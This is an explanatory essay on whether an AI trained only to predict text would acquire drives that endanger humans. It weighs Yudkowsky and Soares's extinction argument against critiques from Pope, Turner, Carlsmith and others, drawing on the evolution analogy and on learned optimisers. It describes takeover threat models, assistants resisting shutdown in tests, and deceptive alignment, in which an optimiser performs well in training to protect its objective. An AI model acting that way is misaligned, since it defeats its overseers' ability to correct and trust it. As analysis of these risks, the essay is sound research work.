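# Would an AI trained only to predict develop drives that humans could not survive?

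## The question and the two arguments

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters until the network predicts text well. What the finished model can do, from translating a letter to writing software, depends on the resulting values.

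Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training leaves a network with drives that nobody chose, and that a sufficiently capable network with such drives would end human life. They think this is likely even for a network trained only to predict. The opposing view is that a machine that only predicts has no preference about what happens in the world and would leave people alone. A "drive" here is a lasting internal tendency to bring about some kind of result, and "wanting" means having a drive. Neither word implies feeling or consciousness.

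### How a network learns to predict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. The model continues the sentence with one of the most likely next words, and in doing so answers the question of who played her.

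In training the text is already complete, which means that every guess has a known right answer. The predictive loss for one guess is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, p, that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(p)

A network that gives the true token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. The loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 at 0.01, and it is zero only at a probability of 1.

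Training lowers the average of this number over an enormous quantity of text. The average is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies, and exaggeration in either direction raises it. Suppose some phrase continues with "rain" 70 per cent of the time and with "snow" the other 30. A network that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611. One that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average loss, 0.765, because its loss is so large when the next word is "snow".

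The procedure that adjusts the parameters is gradient descent. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* leads up to it from a cruder method, local search: take a random strategy for tic-tac-toe, change a handful of its moves, keep the new version if it beats the old one, and repeat. With billions of parameters, trying changes at random would take far too long. Gradient descent calculates the change instead. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly, and the whole list of these rates is the gradient. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

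new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

That formula has no term for what the parameters do inside the network. Gradient descent tends to strengthen any internal mechanism that lowers the loss on the training text, whatever else it might do in other circumstances.

Training also doesn't shape each prediction in isolation. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* explains that a network often processes tens of thousands of tokens in one sequence, and that training adjusts the computation on all of them together. Training can therefore change the computation at an early token to improve predictions of much later ones. "It only predicts the next token" accurately describes how the network is scored, but is misleading about how far ahead its computation can reach.

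A network with only this training is called a base model. It will continue any text in the style it began in, and it has no settled habit of being helpful. Companies turn it into an assistant or an agent by post-training. In the simplest form, according to a University of Illinois course text, developers who have already fed the network as much text as possible train it further on just the kind of text they like. Reinforcement learning goes further by strengthening whatever behaviour led to a higher score on some task.

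The difference matters because most people have only used post-trained models. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were pure predictors but that today's AIs are not. In its example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that the most likely last word of a dirty joke is a swear word, yet it will often give a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

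A model trained only to predict may still pick up some effects of reinforcement learning. *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* notes that open-source developers often use ordinary prediction to train a model on text written by another model that was trained with reinforcement learning.

### The argument for catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, lays out the book's central argument as a short chain of premises. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training. What such AIs most want is a world that humans would find worthless, and a superintelligent one would be in a position to get it. Carlsmith's version is about reward, so it fits today's post-trained systems. Stretching it to cover a pure predictor takes an extra premise, and it helps to make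 the growth of coherent preferences a premise of its own:

1. Training builds drives that correlate with the loss.
2. Greater capability turns those drives into coherent preferences about the future.
3. Acting on those preferences leaves no room for humans.
4. All this holds even when the loss is purely predictive.

The reasoning behind step 1 is that training examines only behaviour, and only on the training examples. Many internal tendencies could yield the same low loss there and come apart elsewhere. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, minds that people grow in this way come to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways", much as natural selection for reproduction left humans with elaborate tastes in food. "Splintering" will serve as a label for this claimed process, in which one loss leaves behind many separate proxy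 goals. (Alignment researchers also speak of "model splintering", which is something else: the trouble that arises when a concept or goal framed in one picture of the world has to carry over to a finer one.)

Step 2 is supposed to turn a collection of proxy goals into a plan. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen explains the intuition with two everyday examples. Someone who drops everything at the sight of ice cream does worse at everything else, will notice this, and will try to correct it. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday. Gillen expects similar pressure on an AI, both during training and while it operates, and thinks the AI will very likely become more coherent in the end, though he is less sure when. This report calls the end point "strange coherence", meaning that the system's preferences are consistent enough for it to act as if it ranked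 whole outcomes on a single scale, but are preferences that nobody intended and that humans would find alien.

Some critics of this step accept much of the rest. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) compared animals, people, human organisations and machine learning models, and found that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* criticises a more demanding notion of coherence than the one in step 2, in which a system has ultimate goals that never change. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals are served by the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The essay suggests that if advanced systems lack unchanging ultimate goals, instrumental convergence may look very different from what its proponents first imagined, to the extent that it appears at all.

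Step 3 depends on that claim. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, states that the AI need not resent anybody. It would pursue something pointless by human standards, and human extinction would be a side effect. People can switch the AI off, and they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes.

Even people who believe this find it hard to say how general it is. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* predicts that AI will kill everyone, but admits to not seeing why almost every goal would make a system "go hard enough". One commenter replied that even a modest laboratory project may need decades of technical progress, and that a system intent on success would want to prevent nuclear war and other interruptions in the meantime. Taking control of the world might then be the most reliable plan. This reply assumes that the system cares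 about raising its chance of success by the last few percentage points, which depends on its preferences and does not follow from its having a goal.

For step 4 the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies offers three reasons, and they are of unequal strength.

- Predicting a complicated world probably requires internal parts that steer, for instance by directing the network's attention to the relevant portion of the problem. This is plausible, but steering one's own computation is a long way from steering the world.
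- The best way to predict something is often to make the prediction come true, as when a scientist designs and runs an experiment. A scientist can act on the apparatus, however. A network in training on recorded text has no such opportunity.
- A system trained to be very good at prediction is unlikely to care only about prediction, and would probably end up with "all sorts of weird and alien pursuits". This is splintering again, now applied to a predictive loss.

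The argument therefore depends mostly on the last reason, and the case about pure predictors is about as strong as the case for splintering under a predictive loss. The question still matters to anyone who hopes to build a safe system by leaving out further training on tasks, though Yudkowsky and Soares call it moot on their page because companies now train their models to complete tasks.

### The argument that a predictor would leave people alone

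The opposing case also comes in four steps:

1. The loss depends on the probabilities that the network gave and on the token that came next, and on nothing else.
2. In training, that token is already on record. No output can alter it, so no change in the world ever lowered the loss.
3. Gradient descent strengthens only what lowered the loss, so it never built a drive to change the world.
4. A system without such a drive has no reason to interfere with people, however capable it becomes.

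Steps 1 and 2 are close to a plain description of training on a fixed collection of text, though they need amending if a model's published output ends up in later training data. Step 3 is the weak point. Gradient descent can't have favoured a drive because of its effects on the world, since those effects never influenced the loss. But it may still have produced a drive as a by-product of machinery it favoured for predicting well. Ruling that out takes a further argument, and this is the main point on which the two sides disagree.

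Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict, say, human preferences would look for ways to make its predictions easier. According to a summary of Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that such systems make predictions without wanting to. Humans, similarly, see without organising their lives around seeing well over the long term.

If Pope is right, a predictor will not cause disaster by rearranging the world to fit its forecasts. But his point also undercuts the popular picture of a harmless machine that wants only to predict accurately. The pessimists reject that picture too, since splintering also implies that the network will not simply want low loss. They and Pope disagree about what it will want instead, or whether it will want anything.

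Few people in this debate fully accept either argument. The reasoning behind Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, comes closest to a pure version of the second argument. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software designer, debated Yudkowsky in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). He acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

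Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two arguments. He doubts the strong form of step 1 of the pessimistic argument, because early training on human writing gives a network concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone tries to shape its motives, and those concepts may then structure the motives. Yet he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look alien if people understood them. His larger disagreement is about what safety requires. He argues that an AI with odd preferences about the long-term future could still be safe if it reliably rejected going rogue, and that this disposition need not be especially human-like.

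### Three questions that people run together

The loss rewards the probability that the model places on the true token. Its formula contains no term for effects on people, whether helpful or harmful.

What the trained network wants, if anything, depends on the mechanism that training built, and the training formula does not settle it. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the network to a person doing a sum. Evolution shaped the person's brain for survival and reproduction, and the brain learned partly by predicting its own sensory input, but the person is thinking about carrying the one, not about either of those goals. In the same way, a network trained to predict need not contain anything that resembles a wish to predict.

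A base model can write in the voice of a character. *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* argues that the agents a language model simulates do not optimise the prediction loss but reproduce the drives of the humans whose writing the model learned from, at least until reinforcement learning or something similar changes them. If a base model continues a story with a villain's scheme, the scheme may reveal little about any goal the network itself has.

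The behavior of a product built on the network depends on post-training, on the instructions and tools that a company adds, and on the people who use it. A forecasting system can have large effects without any drive, because someone acts on its forecasts. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* compares this to a person who is forbidden to act but can still cause harm because others do whatever he tells them to do.

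Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. Some people apply an answer about the loss to the network when they argue that it only predicts tokens and so can't want anything. Others make the reverse mistake when they see a commercial assistant resist shutdown in a test and conclude that prediction produces a will to survive. The assistant has also been through post-training, so its behaviour is evidence about predictive training only if someone can separate the effects of prediction from those of the later training.

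## What the analogy with natural selection shows

The main evidence for splintering comes from biology. Natural selection favoured one quantity, inclusive reproductive fitness, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring and its relatives'. The humans it produced want sweet food, sex, status and friendship. Hardly any want to maximise copies of their genes, and many use contraception.

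*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* clearly describes the parallel with machine learning, although it objects to the analogy. When researchers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, probably involving gradient descent, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs moves. In biology, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain's. Selection favoured fitness, yet brains ended up pursuing other things. A network that gradient descent has shaped for low predictive loss might also end up pursuing something else.

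### One target, many drives

Yudkowsky made the biological half of the argument in 2007, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title adapts a line from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. His main example is the taste bud, a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes an organism want more of whatever it has just eaten. A liking for sugar became common because ancestors who had it ate better and left more descendants. But the taste bud contains no record of that history and can't check whether sugar still helps. Yudkowsky compares it to a screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit the wrong kind of screw.

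Taste buds carry out an old adaptation rather than track fitness. If they tracked fitness, according to *Adaptation Executors*, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but their tastes don't change this way.

Two days later Yudkowsky published a companion essay, "Thou Art Godshatter", about why human drives are so numerous. Fitness makes a poor motive because an animal can't perceive it, it depends on events that may be decades away, and for almost all of human history nobody had the concept. Selection could only strengthen one inclination after another, each towards something close at hand that usually went with leaving descendants. Yudkowsky called the result "a thousand shards of desire". He celebrated this variety, which includes tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge, and thought a mind devoted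 to fitness alone was dull by comparison. His later pessimism about AI draws on the same account of where motives come from.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, writes in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that selection installed behaviour directly in simple organisms, such as growing towards light. In more complicated animals it installed drives such as hunger and lust, and the animals worked out how to satisfy them. Alexander's genes made him hungry, for example, but he had to work out for himself how to open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. The weakness of this arrangement is that people can invent new ways to satisfy their drives within a few years, while selection needs many generations to change the drives.

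### From honey to sucralose

For ancestral humans, sweetness indicated sugar, sugar provided energy, and energy helped them survive and have children. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more children, but the drive it produced was for sweetness. This made little difference at the time, because energy was scarce and an animal that always chose the sweetest of the available roots, fruit and honey usually also got the most energy.

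Ice cream still supplies plenty of energy, but in a rich country extra energy no longer helps anyone to survive or reproduce. Yudkowsky describes how a desire for chocolate leads to eating it, gaining weight, getting fewer dates and having fewer children, so a drive that evolved because it helped people reproduce now has the opposite effect.

Artificial sweetener breaks the first link in the chain, between sweetness and energy. Sucralose is hundreds of times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no energy. Once sucralose is added to the roots, fruit and honey, an animal that takes the sweetest thing available will take the one with the least energy. Only the options have changed, not the drive or the rule. Industrial chemistry made the new option possible, and some people choose it because it has no calories, which lets them satisfy both a taste for sweetness and a wish to be slim.

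Greater capability separates drives from their old target in other cases for the same reason. Two ways of ranking options can match on every option currently available and differ on others. Intelligence and technology make more options available, so someone who searches hard for whatever best satisfies a drive is likely to find something that didn't exist when the two rankings matched. Contraception is another example, since it allows sex without children.

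Yudkowsky and Soares use this material in their 2025 book. Their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" warns against the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the food examples of sucralose and of bear fat with honey and salt, which has more calories than ice cream but which people often like less. The bear fat example also shows that preferences are hard to predict, because an observer who knew only that selection had favoured energy-rich food might well have guessed that people would prefer bear fat, and would hardly have guessed that they would want their dessert frozen.

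Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from such cases that there is no reliable relationship between what developers train an AI for and what it ends up wanting. The food examples support only a weaker conclusion. Human tastes are loosely related to the energy in food. People like ice cream, which is full of sugar and fat, but the relationship fails for sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy.

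### From taste buds to training

In 2022 Yudkowsky turned the biological story into a general claim about machine learning. His *AGI Ruin*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item, he argues that even long training on an exact, very simple loss function doesn't create an internal representation of the loss that the system goes on pursuing in new circumstances. He cites the only known case, in which selection for fitness didn't produce humans who go on pursuing fitness in new circumstances, and adds that he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same again.

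He explains this by an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. A false belief leads to bad predictions, which training corrects. But a goal that matches the loss on every training example and differs from it only elsewhere never causes an error that training could correct. There are many such goals but, he thinks, only roughly one correct picture of the world. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

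Yudkowsky also argues that human behavior diverged from reproductive fitness later than the start of farming. It happened when contraception and much other technology arrived in a single burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. A developer who sees an AI behave well for most of its development could therefore be seeing the equivalent of the farming era, before the divergence.

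The asymmetry explains why predictive training would not remove a stray goal from a pure predictor if the goal never made its predictions worse, but it doesn't explain how the predictor would acquire such a goal.

Yudkowsky has guessed that a system trained very hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that meet the definition of a human, never appeared in its training data, and are much easier to predict than people. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* quotes the guess from a podcast interview. Yudkowsky called it a "very unreliable wild guess", but the things he described are the natural counterpart of sucralose. Low predictive loss corresponds to fitness, and human writing corresponds to fruit and honey. The regular, human-like patterns in that writing correspond to sweetness, because they went along with low loss. The sweetener corresponds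 to an artificial pseudo-human that is more regular than any real one, and food chemistry corresponds to the ability to manufacture it.

This mapping has a gap, because selection directly favoured seeking sugar as well as recognising it, while predictive training on recorded text directly favours only recognition. A taste for sugar spread because animals that had it sought sugar out, and getting it raised their fitness. For Yudkowsky's guess to be right, seeking would have to arise as a by-product of predictive training.

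Pope makes a similar point with his comparison to human eyesight, though he later admitted that he had overclaimed a little. If confusing surroundings often came just before something unpleasant, a person might come to dislike them for their own sake. That would be a real proxy drive, but it would have formed through reinforcement learning, which a base model hasn't had.

A simpler counterpart to sucralose doesn't involve liking anything. Suppose a network learns to copy any phrase that has already occurred twice, because human writers repeat themselves. When the network later continues its own output, one accidental repetition could start the copying, and each copy would make the next more likely, until the network produced the same sentence indefinitely. The mechanism lowered the loss on human text, but in this new setting it would produce text unlike human writing. This malfunction would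 still give the network no reason to fill the world with repeated sentences.

### The objection that selection shapes only the learner

Pope thinks that evolution shows roughly nothing about how hard it is to align machine learning systems. His main reason is that the analogy pairs the human genome with an AI's parameters, when the genome is more like the training code, because both set up a learning process. The connections between brain cells store most of what a person learns, as parameters do in AI. Gradient descent edits the parameters directly, whereas natural selection edits only the genome. Selection could adjust reward circuitry, but everything else depended on each individual's life. Pope compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport when all you can do is shape the fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

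Selection also couldn't keep what individuals learned. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers a single generation of animals, whose members perform many billions of learning steps between them. When they die, what they learned is lost, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits remains. In gradient descent, each step starts from parameters that carry the effects of all the earlier ones.

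In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that a modern person who likes ice cream is a new learner who grew up among supermarkets, not an ancestral hunter encountering them for the first time. Comparing the modern person with the hunter therefore means comparing two training runs on different data. The modern person inherits circuitry that responds to sugar, fat and salt, eats some ice cream, gets a reward and becomes more inclined to eat ice cream, which is how reinforcement learning is supposed to work. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does when it meets new inputs, so Pope thinks the analogy makes AI look less predictable than it is. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions, but concedes that this isn't easy, especially when the reward comes from a learned function whose exact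 form nobody knows.

Pope's account of the mechanism seems right, and it makes the ice cream example much weaker. But his practical lesson doesn't help with a pure predictor, because the predictive loss is already accurate on every training example and developers have no mistaken reward to withhold. An unwanted drive in such a network would have to appear in how an accurately scored system behaves on new inputs. If Pope is right, the ice cream example is not such a case, so it gives little evidence for or against such drives in a pure predictor.

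Defenders of the analogy dispute where Pope draws the line between training and use. A finished language model still adapts to whatever prompt it reads, so one could treat its training as its evolutionary past and the reading of a prompt as its lifetime. Ice cream would then resemble a novel prompt. Defenders also point out that an AI that keeps learning as it works will meet situations that no developer has labelled. Its developers, like natural selection, will have set the reward mechanism but not each reward. This second reply has some force against Pope's advice for such agents, but it doesn't apply to a base model whose parameters no longer change.

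*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist named Doomimir and an optimist named Simplicia, gives a more general reply. Doomimir says he keeps returning to evolution because it is the only example of an outer optimisation loop producing an inner general intelligence. He accepts that gradient descent differs from natural selection but doesn't think the differences affect his conclusions. The list on MIRI's website makes the same argument, and warns against explaining away the one observed case by saying that gradient descent has less of an "information bottleneck".

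The bottleneck is the small size of the genome, which limits how much selection can build into a brain. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, which critics find reassuring because developers can then shape a network in more detail. Yudkowsky finds it worrying, because he thinks the bottleneck pushed selection towards simple solutions and that gradient descent will do something weirder without it. Pope replies that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simple functions, and that selection, which tunes a learner, isn't comparable with gradient descent, which tunes learned behaviour. Without measurements, the bottleneck is weak evidence for either side.

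### Rewards, children and dogs

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has criticised the 2022 list item by item, thinks Yudkowsky picked the wrong process for the analogy. Human reward circuitry also shapes human values, and it does so within a single life, through many small updates that mix prediction and reinforcement. This is closer to how developers train AI than natural selection is, and it has happened billions of times. Brains differ from artificial networks, but Turner argues that natural selection differs more in nearly all the same respects.

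He also objects to treating a loss function as a statement of what the system should want. He sees it as a tool, like a chisel, and thinks the useful question is what shape it produces. He is therefore not alarmed by the mere fact that humans don't pursue fitness.

Turner's comparison still supports part of step 1. People generally don't devote their lives to making their reward circuits fire, and Turner counts human values as a departure from the reward system. He and Yudkowsky agree that training usually fails to make its target the learner's goal. They disagree about how much that failure matters, since many of the people who learned from rewards this way turned out decent.

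Turner has another argument against the claim that abilities outrun good behaviour. Suppose an AI comes to care about bananas early in its training. It then has a reason to steer the rest of its training to keep caring about them, because otherwise there will be fewer bananas. He calls this argument reasonably strong, though not airtight. Such steering would protect a bad drive as well as a good one, and the argument assumes that the AI already has a drive and some influence over its own training.

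The most hopeful version of the analogy compares training an AI to raising a child. Alexander put it to Yudkowsky in a published conversation about the goals of AI systems. Adults reward and punish children, who often come to hold the values they are taught rather than just learning to avoid getting caught, and perhaps an AI could internalise values in the same way. Yudkowsky has long answered that the child brings most of the necessary machinery. Natural selection equipped children to take on certain values from the people around them, and the same upbringing might have quite different effects on a system without that equipment. He has likened overlooking this difference to taking a lever from a control panel and expecting it to work without the machine behind it.

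This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects kind treatment alone to produce a kind AI, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's own analogy. If human values depend heavily on peculiar inherited machinery, so does the human taste for ice cream, and neither reliably shows what gradient descent will do in a network without that machinery.

A recent response to the book, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to dog breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and decide which behaviour to favour. Over about ten thousand years, dogs acquired stronger hormonal responses to human faces than wolves have, along with smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts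 every parameter using examples chosen for the purpose and doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. It can also give a network concepts that no breeder could put into a genome, such as human welfare, though a network could have a concept without being motivated by it.

One limit of the comparison with dog breeding, noted in the post, is that a superintelligent dog might decide to replace humans with better owners. A more important limit for a pure predictor is that breeders select for friendly behaviour, and training on prediction alone does not. Developers can choose the text, but the loss gives as much credit for predicting a cruel character's next word as for predicting a kind one's. Breeding is more like post-training, in which developers do favour the behaviour they want.

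### How much one case can establish

Humans don't simply pursue what the process that shaped them was selecting for. This one example is enough to refute some people's assumption that minds always do, so the analogy succeeds in showing that splintering, or something very like it, can happen.

A weaker version of the point doesn't depend on biology. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a trained model acts so as to satisfy its training objective. The belief is false because of three familiar kinds of error. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample, and the search may stop before it reaches the best parameters. But a language model with all three errors may simply be a somewhat worse predictor, and need not have a different objective.

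We can learn much less from the analogy about how often splintering happens. Suppose, generously, that human evolution counts as one fair draw from all the processes that could produce a general intelligence, and that someone starts out thinking every frequency of splintering from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After one draw in which splintering occurred, their average estimate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, but their 95 per cent range still runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. Counting the billions of people alive today doesn't narrow that range, because they all share one evolutionary history. And if Pope is even partly right about the levels, human evolution wasn't a fair draw for gradient descent.

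The analogy also doesn't show what the drives would be or how much damage they would do. Selection left humans with cruelty and ambition, but also with affection for their children, for strangers and for other species. Humans have also done well by the crude measure of numbers, with more than eight billion alive despite contraception. Pessimists can answer that contraception is recent and that the separation from fitness has only begun, but they can't easily say where it leads. Their own bear fat example shows how hard it would have been to predict ice cream from a pressure towards energy-rich food. It would be at least as hard to predict whether a network would want anything in the outside world from the formula for its predictive loss.

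## What learning to predict builds inside a network

The text a network learns to predict limits what internal machinery can work, even though the formula for predictive loss doesn't specify any. For example, a network that predicts chess commentary well must in some way keep track of the pieces. Several writers have tried to infer from the prediction task what else a good predictor would contain, and whether any of it would count as a drive.

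### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) disputes the claim that a network trained on human writing can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. Its example is a list, which probably exists somewhere on the internet, where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A network predicting the line from left to right sees the product first and has to find the factors, which is much harder.

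The line "8051, 83, 97" lists a number followed by its two prime factors. If each number is one token, a network that can't factor, but has learned that the second number is always one of the 21 two-digit primes, might spread its probability evenly over them, for a loss of about 3.04 on that number. A network that can factor would have a loss close to zero. Training therefore favors an ability that the person who wrote the list never needed. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers, and uses the example only to show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer.

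Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same difficulty. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in a laboratory, so predicting it in full would mean predicting the outcome of the experiment. A writer may polish a passage for days, while the network has to predict each word of it in a fairly small number of consecutive steps. Writers also make mistakes they don't foresee, and a network predicts their text better if it can predict those mistakes. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play someone's errors without being prone to them.

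These examples refute the supposed ceiling. Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if the network solved the task by thinking as humans do, because the task is different from being a human, and harder. If so, this would support step 1 of the pessimistic argument, since a mind unlike ours seems more likely to have drives unlike ours.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agreed that the network's abilities aren't capped at human level but rejected the reasoning used to conclude that it thinks differently from people. He argued that human brains also predict their own sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would require understanding nearly everything. With unlimited resources the two tasks are about equally hard, so the difficulty of the network's task can't show that it thinks differently. Brains and networks have limited resources in practice, and what they learn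 depends on where effort improves their predictions. Yudkowsky answered that he had been arguing against a human-level cap and hadn't meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks.

Kulveit applied his point to human error. Some errors are systematic, and often the simplest way to predict one is to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it. Others are close to random, and a limited system would waste effort trying to predict them. Pressure to predict could therefore make a network's thinking more human in some ways and less human in others. A commenter used a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that a hard task doesn't necessarily teach a learner the skills needed to master it. In this version, you see your opponent's move in advance, but it is encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player who simply guesses still wins a third of the time without learning anything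 about codes.

A commenter in the same discussion proposed a test of how human a model's thinking is. The model first predicts how a news story will turn out, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from repeating useful steps of human thought. The commenter expected a perfect predictor to gain almost nothing from the human steps, but thought AI would transform the world well before anyone built such a predictor.

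A network can compute in an inhuman way without having inhuman goals. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic researchers traced the way the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model must track how many characters it has used on the current line. A separate feature for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the expected length of the line by what amounts to a rotation. This strange method serves the ordinary purpose of predicting a line break. Alexander adds that the brain cells that help people track their location seem to use similarly odd geometry.

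The line-break example fits Alexander's distinction between the task that shaped a network and the thinking that resulted. One reviewer complained that Yudkowsky's title blurs this distinction, because the examples show that the training task is prediction but leave open whether the trained network is itself a predictor. The difficulty of the task is good evidence that capable models will have great ability and some unfamiliar internal mechanisms, but it doesn't settle whether those mechanisms pursue any goals.

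### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives a more exact account of how a network could come to pursue something. It calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in a bottle is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A network that ran through possible plans, predicted the result of each and chose the best by its own objective would be a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser".

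Gradient descent might build such a network because search copes well with variety. Suppose the training tasks come in N kinds, each needing its own solution. Training has a total amount of optimisation, P, to spend. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of candidates still in play. Training can spend everything on tuning a separate response to each kind of task. Or it can spend part of the total, f(x), on building a general search routine that supplies x bits of optimisation whenever the network runs. The optimisation available for each task is then

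(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide the tuning among N kinds of task, while the search routine serves each of them in full. If each bit of search takes c bits of tuning to build, then f(x) = cx, and adding one bit of search changes the total for each kind of task by 1 − c/N. Search is therefore worth building whenever N is greater than c. If c is 1,000, search is worth building for a network that faces a million kinds of task but not for one that faces 100.

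Internet text is extremely varied, so the formula seems to favour learned optimisers in language models. But Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and note that x has an upper limit, because a network can do only so much computation when it runs. Many language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a search can be before they produce the next token. Hubinger and colleagues argue that tight limits on running time favour ready-made rules of thumb. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so training may never reach a whole search routine if half of one is useless.

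However, training with a strong bias towards compact solutions might produce a general maze-solver from a single enormous maze. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than a turn-by-turn description of the route through that one.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument about predicting people applies most directly to language models. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need machinery that can plan, and it could reuse that machinery for its own purposes. Predicting a human decision might even require running something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another".

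If training does build a learned optimiser, the optimiser may pursue a proxy goal instead of the training objective, because training depends only on the network's outputs. In a set of mazes where every door is red, a system that seeks doors behaves exactly like one that seeks red things, but the two would behave differently if the doors were blue. A proxy can also require less computation. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe without further thought, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

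This second reason is much weaker for a predictor. The child needs a stand-in for reproduction because reproduction is so far off, whereas training scores each prediction against the next token. A network may well need shortcuts for working out that token, but such a shortcut is closer to a rough belief about text than to a goal.

### Internal goals that would lower the loss

Some internal searches would plausibly help a network predict. To continue the list of primes, for example, it could try numbers until it found one that divides 8,051 evenly. This search has an objective, but the objective comes from that line of text and wouldn't help the network predict the next page.

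A network also has a more general need to allocate computation, which is the internal steering that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. It predicts better if some part of it picks out the relevant earlier passages of a long document or drops an interpretation that no longer fits. One could fairly describe that part as having the goal of reducing uncertainty about the coming text. This goal would be the same on every page, so it resembles a lasting drive more than the search for factors does, but the part's work ends when the network has produced its probabilities.

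Modelling a planner comes closest to what the pessimists fear. To predict the next move in a recorded game between two chess masters, a network might search through possible moves and score each by how much it helps White. It would then be running a real search with a real objective. But one move later it has to do the same for Black, and a page later it may be predicting a recipe. If it kept scoring moves by how much they helped White, it would predict Black's moves badly and training would correct it. Predictive loss therefore favours a planning routine that takes its goal from the context.

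For such a routine to become a drive, it would have to keep a goal even when the text gave no reason for that goal, and the goal would have to influence the output only where this did not increase the training loss. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser performs well in training so that training will not alter its objective. Such an optimiser would need to represent roughly what training selects for, predict that the threat of modification will end, and have an objective that extends past the next parameter update.

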